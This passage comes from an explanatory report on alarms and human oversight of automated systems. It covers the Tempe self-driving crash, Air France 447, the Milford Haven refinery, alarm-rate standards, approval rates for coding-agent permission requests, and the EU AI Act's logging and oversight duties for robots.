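Investigators who went to the accident site at the same hour found the visibility considerably better than in the forward-facing video, where the pedestrian becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact. A police officer who drove the car there slowly could see a colleague in similar dark clothing from 194 m away. Someone who knows the accident only from the video could easily conclude that no driver could have seen the pedestrian in time.

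When someone judges an operator from a recording, the camera picture beside the decision record may show less than people at the scene saw. It may also show more, for example when an infrared camera detects a person in the dark.

For a remote operator, though, the camera picture may be the only view. If someone had been supervising the Tempe car over a video link with a 0.4-second delay, the figure used earlier for the live view, the pedestrian would have appeared on the screen 1.6 seconds before the impact. If the operator had taken one second to react, the car would have started braking with about 11 m left, roughly half the distance it needed to stop, even if the command had reached it instantly. The car would probably have hit her even with an attentive remote operator, although an attentive driver in the car could have stopped.

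Brighter video, a lidar view or an infrared picture could have given the remote operator more time. Before relying on remote supervision, an engineer can place a dummy on the route at night and measure when it first becomes recognisable on the operator's own screen. Testing the camera alone would miss the effects of compression, delay and picture size.

### Air France 447: a warning that fell silent

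A warning on Air France flight 447 came in time, unlike the one in Tempe, but it stopped while the danger was getting worse. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals probably blocked its Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and a little over four minutes later the aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

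The warning was for a stall, in which the wings lose lift because the angle at which they meet the oncoming air (the angle of attack) is too steep. Pilots normally lower the nose to reduce this angle. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French civil aviation accident investigator, gives the sequence of events.

| Time (UTC) | Aircraft | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|
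| 2:10:05 | Autopilot disconnects at about 35,000 ft; the copilot who is flying raises the nose | Sounds twice, briefly |
| 2:10:51 | Near the top of its climb, with an angle of attack of about 6° and rising; he raises the nose further | Starts to sound continuously |
| About 2:11:45 | Falling at about 10,000 ft per minute, with an angle of attack above 40° | Stops after 54 seconds |
| Shortly after 2:12:15 | The copilot lowers the nose and the angle of attack decreases | Sounds again |
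| 2:14:28 | Hits the sea with the nose 16° up | Recording ends |

An earlier BEA note, reprinted in ATC Network's *Initial accident investigation report on the Airbus A330-203 flight AF 447*, explains why the stall warning went silent. When the measured airspeed is below 60 knots (111 km/h), the aircraft's systems treat the angle of attack as invalid and ignore it. That is reasonable when an aircraft is moving slowly on the ground, but in the air it meant that the warning stopped because the stall had become so severe.

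The stall warning was then silent while the copilot held the nose up. When he began to lower it, which was the correct response, the measured speed rose above the limit, the angle of attack reading became valid again and the warning returned. A pilot who treated silence as a sign of recovery would have concluded that lowering the nose had caused the stall.

No one can know whether he reasoned this way. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the pilots never mentioned the warning. They had also failed to act on it while it sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The aircraft was already in a stall when the warning went silent, so the silence cannot have caused the stall, but it could have made recovery harder.

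Other parts of the display made the situation harder to understand. The flight computers had rejected the speed measurements, but the message screen did not show this. It listed the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, in rapidly changing messages, and one copilot used up time and attention reading them aloud. A warehouse robot's log would have the same flaw if it listed "route cancelled", "speed limited" and "job late" but omitted the lidar fault that caused all three.

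The flight directors, green bars that show a pilot how to steer, disappeared and reappeared several times without anyone switching them on. BEA suggests that this made them more credible, since a pilot may assume that bars that return are valid again. It also suggests that they may have influenced the pilot's response to the stall warning. The warning was mainly a sound. Its light also comes on for other faults, and the mark that normally appears with it on the speed scale had disappeared along with the speed data. The warning depended on the angle of attack, but AVweb notes that the pilots had no direct display of it.

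Training explains at least as much of the accident. The copilots had practised recovering from stalls at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning. They had little preparation for flying by hand at high altitude, where the margin before a stall is small. After the autopilot disconnected, neither connected the missing speed readings with the emergency procedure for that fault. The captain had left to rest without formally naming his replacement. Airbus and Air France had also recognised weaknesses in the speed probes, but modifications had begun only two days before the accident.

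There is also some evidence of a cry-wolf effect. At cruising altitude, once the aircraft had lost its normal protections, moderate turbulence could set off a short stall warning when there was no serious danger. BEA studied earlier flights with faulty speed readings and found that other crews had also tended to dismiss such warnings as false. It therefore thought that other pilots might well fail to respond to the first warning, as this crew did. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary, the investigation left open whether the crew thought the warnings were false or mistook the aircraft's shaking for a sign that it was flying too fast.

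The investigators could not fully reconstruct the cockpit display. The flight recorder stored about 1,300 parameters, including the speeds shown on the left-hand screen and the standby instrument, but not the speed on the right-hand screen, in front of the copilot who was flying.

BEA's 41 recommendations included a review of how the stall warning works at very low speeds, Flying reports. For a robot, the remedy is a third alarm state. A guard that measures the distance to people should show "person too close", "no person too close" or "cannot measure". If the last two look the same on the screen, an operator will see a green band or an empty alarm list when the lidar has failed. DAM has this weakness when its hardware guard returns a pass without any hardware data. A short on-screen explanation of which measurements an alarm depends on would also help, because operators cannot be expected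 to remember them. On the A330, even the pilots' documentation did not describe how the stall warning worked.

### Milford Haven: too many alarms and no overview

Operators can also lose track of a situation when their alarms are working. On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a report by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists two faults in the control-room display. The screens gave operators no adequate overview of the process, and an excessive number of alarms made their response less effective.

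The display also showed a control valve as open when it was shut. An operator cannot detect such an error from the valve's symbol and needs other measurements, such as a flow that stays at zero or a level that keeps rising. An overview would put these next to one another. The same reasoning supports showing a robot's commanded speed beside its actual speed.

HSE traces the valve problem to poor maintenance of the plant and its instruments. The company had also modified the plant without assessing the possible consequences, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Although a better screen would not have repaired the valve, it might have helped operators see earlier that they needed to shut the unit down. The summary does not give enough detail to tell how likely that was.

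Unlike the steady stream of false alarms in the laboratory experiments, the alarms in a flood may all be true. One fault sets off many alarms, and operators have to find the cause among its effects while more alarms arrive. Suppose the wireless network in a warehouse fails and 40 robots stop. If each robot sounds its own alarm and an operator spends 8 to 14 seconds on each, as in Manzey and colleagues' experiments, working through the list takes about five to nine minutes, and the one alarm about a person beneath a robot may be the last the operator reaches.

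The software could show "network lost, 40 robots stopped" as one alarm. It would have to list any robot with a different or additional fault separately, because otherwise the summary would hide the alarm for the robot with a person beneath it. An engineer could test this rule by replaying a recorded network failure and adding a second fault to one robot.

### Hospital monitors and air traffic alerts

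Accident reports describe the rare days when an alarm failed to help. Learning how people treat alarms the rest of the time requires records from ordinary working days.

Bedside monitors in intensive care sound alarms when a patient's heart rhythm, breathing or blood pressure appears abnormal. Drew and colleagues (2014) counted these alarms. Experts reviewed the stored heart signals behind many of the heart-rhythm alarms and judged most of those alarms false. The method measures the quality of the alarms well because the experts could study each signal without hurrying. But a count of alarms does not measure how nurses responded, so it cannot by itself show that false alarms led anyone to ignore a patient in danger.

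A 2009 study by Wickens and colleagues examined how air traffic controllers responded to conflict alerts, which warn that two aircraft may come too close. The researchers found little sign that frequent false alerts made controllers ignore true ones. This evidence comes from professionals handling real aircraft, and it conflicts with a simple version of the cry-wolf effect.

The difference probably comes largely from what people know before the alarm sounds. A controller is already watching the aircraft on a radar screen and planning how to keep them apart. The alert often concerns a pair the controller has noticed and can check at a glance. Even a false alert may be understandable, because the two aircraft really were approaching each other before one turned. A nurse, by contrast, may be with another patient when a monitor sounds and have to walk to the bedside to discover a loose sensor.

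The consequences of an error also differ. A controller who ignores a true alert risks a collision within minutes, and everyone in the room knows this. Many monitor alarms resolve on their own before anyone reaches the bed, so staff learn that waiting is usually harmless, even though it is sometimes dangerous.

A warehouse operator who supervises three robots with their cameras in view resembles the controller, and may tolerate a fair number of false alarms. An operator who is responsible for 40 robots and also answers the telephone is more like the nurse, and has to work out what is happening each time an alarm sounds. Manzey and colleagues found a similar divide in the laboratory, where people checked even very unreliable alarms until they had too much other work. A company therefore can't adopt the false-alarm rate that is acceptable in air traffic control unless its operators have a similar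 view of the situation and time to use it.

Fear of false alarms can also weaken oversight before an operator hears any. In Tempe, the engineers were worried about false alarms, so they designed the software to hold back the brakes without alerting the operator, even though she needed a warning.

### What an approval rate shows

Some AI systems ask for permission instead of sounding an alarm. A coding agent, which writes software and runs commands on a computer, may ask the user before it deletes a file or sends data over the internet. A robot could ask in the same way before it resumes a route through a closed aisle. Even if users approve nearly every request, the approval rate alone doesn't show that they have stopped reading the requests.

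Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of which would be harmful. One user reads each request carefully, and another approves 99% of them without reading them.

| | Careful user | User who does not read |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests approved | 990 of 990 | About 980 of 990 |
| Harmful requests approved | 0 of 10 | About 10 of 10 |
| Approval rate | 99% | 99% |

Both users have the same approval rate, although the first prevented all the harm and the second almost none. A lower rate wouldn't prove that a user was preventing more harm, because the user may reject harmless requests when the wording is confusing, or reject one in ten at random to look attentive.

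A 99% approval rate means users stopped at most 1% of the proposed actions. If each of the 1,000 requests took five seconds, users spent 83 minutes to stop at most ten actions. That time may be well spent if the actions would have wiped a disk, but wasted if they would have created a file in the wrong folder. The count of stopped actions excludes any harmful actions that the agent never proposed because its developers knew it would have to ask a person.

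To find out whether people are checking, a developer has to measure approval rates separately for harmful and harmless requests. Few harmful requests occur naturally, so researchers could plant some in a test environment where approving them has no consequences. With only 20 planted requests, a user who rejects them all could still approve as many as 14% of harmful requests in general, at the usual 95% confidence level.

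Response times also help show whether a user read a command before approving it. A user who approves a long command in half a second cannot have read it. Slow approval is weaker evidence, because a user who takes 30 seconds may have been reading the command or doing something else.

The same applies to requests to restart a robot after a denial. If operators restart a stopped robot 98 times out of 100, most of the stops may have been unnecessary, or the operators may be restarting robots without looking. An investigator could take a random sample of the approved restarts and check the camera and lidar data from the moment each operator pressed the button. If the data showed a person in the robot's path, either the operator missed the person or the screen failed to show them, and the screen recording would help to tell which.

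## What alarm standards and law require

Engineers deciding when a stopped robot should sound an alarm can borrow rules from refineries and chemical plants. Two standards for those industries, ISA-18.2 from the International Society of Automation and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, define an alarm in the same way. In the definition quoted in Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), an alarm is a sound or visual signal that alerts the operator to faulty equipment, a deviation in the process or another "abnormal condition requiring a timely response".

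exida's *Alarm Management*, from a consultancy for industrial safety, explains the definition phrase by phrase. The signal must be meant for the operator, not for an engineer, a technician or a manager. It must indicate a problem, so a stopped pump or a closed valve doesn't count if that is its normal state. A limit can also store data or trigger a control action without being an alarm, which describes most of what a robot's guard does.

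### Which denials are alarms

When the guard clamps the robot's speed near a picker, nothing abnormal has happened, because people walk around this warehouse all day. The operator also has nothing to do. The system should therefore log the clamp in the decision record without making a sound.

exida's *When is an alarm not an alarm* describes three other kinds of notification. An alert reports an abnormal condition that needs attention but doesn't meet the criteria for an alarm. A prompt needs a timely response but is part of normal operation, such as a request for authorisation. A notice needs no timely response. The table applies these categories to the warehouse robot.

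| Event | What the operator has to do | Category |
|---|---|---|
| The guard denies one command and passes the next | Nothing | Record only |
| The lidar window is getting dirty | Have it cleaned this week | Alert |
| The robot asks for a route round a taped-off aisle | Approve or refuse the route | Prompt |
| The guard keeps denying commands for 30 seconds | Find out what is blocking the robot | Alarm |
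| The guard orders a stop and the wheels keep turning | Halt nearby robots and warn people | Alarm |
| The robot has stopped and a person is kneeling in front of it | Check on the person and prevent a restart | Alarm |
| The guard stops sending verdicts | Halt the robot until the guard works again | Alarm |

The 30-second limit is an assumption, and a company would have to choose its own. The failed stop needs the most care because an operator can't react fast enough to prevent the first collision. The alarm is useful only if the operator can still do something that helps a few seconds later.

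By this definition, DAM's gauge alerts the operator too early, because one denial raises it to "critical" even if the fallback has worked and the arm is safely holding its position.

### Testing 144 false denials

The best-known benchmarks for alarm systems come from the two standards and from Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a guide now in its fourth edition. Emerson, which makes industrial control systems, publishes a table of typical targets and action limits (the levels at which a company should start correcting the problem). The last column shows what would happen if each of the 144 false denials from the earlier shift calculation sounded a high-priority alarm.

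| Measure for one operator | Target | Action limit | One robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms per hour | Under 12 | Over 18 | 18 |
| Alarms per 10 minutes | 1 to 2 | Over 3 | 3 |
| Share of 10-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | Under 1% | Over 5% | 0.03% |
| Low-priority share | About 80% | Under 50% | 0% |
| Medium-priority share | About 15% | Over 25% | 0% |
| High-priority share | About 5% | Over 15% | 100% |

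A single robot therefore misses the hourly target and is exactly at the action limit. Emerson's table also has a daily target of fewer than 288 alarms, which is 12 an hour for 24 hours. The robot's 144 false alarms are for one shift only. Over three shifts, it would produce 432, which is again exactly the action limit.

With 40 such robots, the operator would hear 720 false alarms an hour. If false denials come in runs of 20 and are grouped so that each run sounds one alarm, one robot produces about one alarm an hour, well within the target. But 40 robots still produce 36 an hour, twice the action limit. To keep the total below 12 an hour, each robot can sound at most two alarms per shift on average, including real ones.

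An alarm flood begins when alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example and considers the flood over once the rate falls below five in ten minutes. The OPC Foundation, which maintains a communication standard for industrial equipment, uses the same example of ten. We calculated the 0.03% in the table by assuming that false denials are independent. If they are, one robot would cause a flood by chance about once in 70 shifts. In the earlier example, where a wireless network fails and 40 robots each sound an alarm, the eleventh alarm starts the flood, probably within seconds.

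The priority shares exist because a "high" label loses its meaning when most alarms have it. Of the 160 alarms per shift in the earlier 40-robot example, about 8 should be high priority, 24 medium and 128 low. Hills compared company alarm data with the standards in a thesis and found that companies tended to label too many alarms as high priority, on average five to six times the standard's share. Robot engineers may do the same, because any denial can be described as a safety matter. Priority is better based on how much harm a missed alarm would cause and how little time the operator has to respond.

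Some of the measures don't transfer well. Emerson's table sets a target of about 5% or less for the share of alarms that come from the ten most frequent ones, with an action limit of 20%. In a plant with many different alarms, a higher share points to a few faulty instruments. However well it worked, a guard with only eight alarm rules would always score 100%.

### What the benchmarks rest on

According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, the performance targets in EEMUA 191, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 are based largely on the practical experience of the companies whose staff sat on the committees. The target of 12 alarms an hour, for example, doesn't come from an experiment in which operators missed hazards above that rate. Chemical Engineering calls the targets a reasonable starting point for companies beginning to manage their alarms.

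There is evidence that plants can meet these alarm-rate targets. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) reports results from 37 operator consoles in refineries and petrochemical plants. In normal operation, about a third of the consoles had fewer than one alarm per ten minutes, the rate EEMUA recommends. About another quarter had one or two, which EEMUA considers manageable, and the remaining consoles, roughly two in five, had more. The results don't show whether operators at the quieter consoles made fewer mistakes.

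Other published limits are no firmer. ABB's *A simple way to know if your alarm management system is doing its job well* suggests a maximum of about six alarms per operator hour, which an ABB engineer describes as a guideline much simplified from ISA-18.2. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm System Management*, a text on an engineering forum, mentions a study in which operators were overloaded when they answered 20 or more alarms an hour and made more than 14 control adjustments. The 40-robot example also has 20 alarms an hour. However, the text doesn't name the study, so readers can't check how it measured overload.

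IEC 62682 is also a standard for the process industries (IEC, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries*). A plant operator usually supervises one connected process and knows how a closed valve affects the tank behind it. Forty robots are in forty different places, and their supervisor may learn nothing about one robot from an alarm about another. The supervisor has to find out where the robot is, what it was carrying and who is nearby before deciding what to do.

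The time each alarm takes to handle matters as much as the number of alarms. Suppose 12 alarms an hour arrive at random. If each takes 15 seconds, the operator is busy for three minutes an hour, and 5% of new alarms arrive while another is still open. If each takes two minutes, because the operator has to phone someone in the aisle, that share rises to 40%. Both operators meet the same benchmark, but the second will often keep a robot, and possibly a person in front of it, waiting.

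The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms*, a companion to EEMUA 191, similarly argues that companies should consider factors other than the number of alarms. For a robot fleet, the benchmarks are most useful as a warning. A display that shows more than 18 alarms an hour almost certainly needs work, but one that shows fewer than 12 could still overload an operator whose alarms take a long time to resolve.

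### Reviewing alarms and silencing them

In a review that alarm engineers call "rationalisation", a group goes through every alarm proposed for a plant. Instrumentation Tools recommends that the group consider the consequences of missing an alarm before assigning its priority. The company should then document the alarm's settings and give operators a procedure for responding.

In the warehouse, the group could include an operator, a robot engineer and the person responsible for safety. They might start with "guard denied a command" and find no action for the operator to take. The event would then stay in the log but no longer sound an alarm. "Guard denied commands for 30 seconds" would remain an alarm, because the operator can look at the camera and send a colleague. The review has to continue after the robots start work, since an alarm that was quiet during testing may sound constantly once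 the staff rearrange the racks. Hills found that very frequent alarms distort the performance figures for the whole system, so a company should find and fix them quickly.

Operators may want to suppress the alarm temporarily, which is called shelving, until someone repairs the fault. Suppose a shadow in aisle 4 keeps triggering the "person too close" alarm, and the operator shelves it for an hour. If two real hazards of the same kind occur at random times in an eight-hour shift, there is a 23% chance that at least one falls within that hour. The guard would still stop the robot, but the operator would get no alarm about the person in front of it.

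Longer suppression is worse, because people forget about it. The next shift may take over a silent screen without knowing that a colleague silenced it. Instrumentation Tools therefore advises companies to make sure that shelved alarms become active again when they matter. For robots, the software could:

- end every suppression automatically, for example after 30 minutes or at a change of shift;
- limit it to one rule, one robot and one aisle;
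- show a permanent list of suppressed alarms, with the name of the person who silenced each one and the reason;
- store the suppression in the same recording as the safety decisions.

An investigator needs the last item to know whether an operator ignored an alarm or never received it. The software should also keep enforcing the guard's limits while an alarm is shelved, since shelving is meant only to silence the signal.

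Software can suppress an alarm automatically, as happened on Air France 447 when the stall warning stopped because the measured speed was too low. A rule such as "no alarms while the robot is charging" deserves the same review as the alarm itself, because it hides the fault if the charger overheats or the robot wrongly reports that it is charging.

### What the EU AI Act asks of logs and people

Alarm standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, though Siemens notes that regulators and insurers treat ISA-18.2 as good engineering practice. The European Union's AI Act creates legal duties, the strictest of which apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Some of these fall on the provider, which develops or sells the system, and others on the deployer, which uses it.

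The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log has to help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk, and support monitoring after the sale and during use. Article 12 lists specific contents, such as the start and end of each use and the data that led to a match, only for certain biometric systems. It doesn't mention proposed commands, denied commands or rule versions. A log of only the times when a robot was switched on would probably not help anyone identify a risk, but the article doesn't specify how much more the log must contain.

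The European Commission's *Article 14* says that a high-risk system must be designed, including with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The article lists what those people must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column gives possible ways to meet each point in the warehouse.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Possible measure in the warehouse |
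|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits and notice anomalies | Mark areas the lidar cannot see; show when the guard is silent |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Train operators with recordings in which the guard missed a person |
| Interpret the output correctly | Show the reason and the limit beside each denial |
| Disregard or override the output | Let the operator refuse a restart that the software recommends |
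| Intervene or bring the system to a halt in a safe state | Provide a stop button and define what a safe stop is |

The last point needs thought for the household robot with the hot pan, because stopping may not be safe at the moment someone presses the button.

Article 14 names automation bias, which is unusual for a law, but it requires only that the system enable people to "remain aware" of the tendency. In the vehicle experiments, telling people to be careful did not make their decisions more accurate. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. Even if a provider delivers an excellent screen and a warning about automation bias, the warehouse can still assign 40 robots to one operator who also answers the telephone.

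The Act requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The deployer must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months. An arm that ran DAM for eight hours every day would produce about 15 to 73 GB in that time, so storage is hardly an obstacle. The eight-second memory in the draft standard for robot flight recorders would fall far short of six months.

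### A log that nobody can read

A company can keep a complete log that no operator understands. For example, the wheel-slip guard's record may well help satisfy Article 12, but an operator can't interpret its "residual 5.391" because the threshold is missing.

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, its known risks, the measures for human oversight and, where relevant, how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs. Article 13 mainly addresses the company that uses the robot, while Article 14 concerns the person who oversees it.

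An inspector can check a logging duty by looking for the entries in a recording, but checking whether a display is understandable requires testing it with people. The company could use the blank-screen test described earlier and keep the results as evidence. None of the three articles sets a pass mark for such a test or requires a timeline with sensor data. Article 14 also allows a provider to leave some oversight measures to the deployer, so training could cover part of what the screen doesn't explain.

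### When the duties apply to robots

As of December 2026, Articles 12 and 14 of the EU AI Act do not yet apply, although the first post in *The accountability gap in ROS2* claimed they were "now in force" for high-risk autonomous systems. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start to apply in stages. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these two articles and changed how they apply to machines.

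An AI system can be high-risk under the AI Act because of its use, such as remote biometric identification. It can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and an independent body must assess that product. The Omnibus moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few articles of the Act apply directly, and these do not include Articles 12, 13, 14 or 26.

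| Date | What begins to apply | Effect on the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation | Covers new robots sold in the EU |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses | Only if the robot also has such a use, for example identifying people by their faces |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in other regulated products; latest date for equivalent rules in machinery law | Covers high-risk AI in the robot, through machinery law |

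By August 2028, the Commission has to write the relevant AI requirements, including those on logs, transparency and oversight, into the Machinery Regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* concludes that the protection has moved rather than disappeared. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, is more cautious and points out that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Article 26 is not on the list of provisions that the Commission must carry over, so a warehouse that uses robots shouldn't assume that its duties to keep logs for six months and assign trained people will reappear in the same form.

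The Machinery Regulation itself applies much sooner. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces a 2006 directive, sets health and safety requirements for the design and construction of machines. The essential requirements are in Annex III. EUROGIP notes that the regulation addresses software, autonomous systems, cybersecurity and AI. A manufacturer that plans to sell the warehouse robot in 2027 therefore can't wait until 2028 to address the safety of its software.

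Some guards will also need an independent assessment. According to a European Parliament summary, this is compulsory for six categories of machinery. One category is safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A guard that compares joint speeds with written limits would not be in that category. The learned safety module from the Chalmers thesis might be, but it is unclear from the phrase alone whether a module that stops learning before delivery is "self-evolving".

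Participants in the forum thread came to a similar view of the law. The developer who started the thread later wrote that, for many robots, the Machinery Regulation is a more direct obligation than Articles 12 and 14. The thread also discussed Germany's law on remote driving, which is more specific about records. Quaill, the program that checks finished recordings, includes a set of rules based on the record that this law prescribes. Software can test a recording against a fixed list like this more easily than against the general wording of Article 12.

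Manufacturers also work with technical standards for robots. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, such as the warehouse robot, and ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots such as arms. People in the forum thread discussed ISO 3691-4 only in relation to stop functions, so the thread doesn't establish whether the standards have rules on operators' screens. A company should check the current editions for requirements on status indicators, warnings and instructions before it claims that its display complies. A truck that stops correctly in front of a person may satisfy the rules for its stop function even if its operator doesn't know why it stopped.
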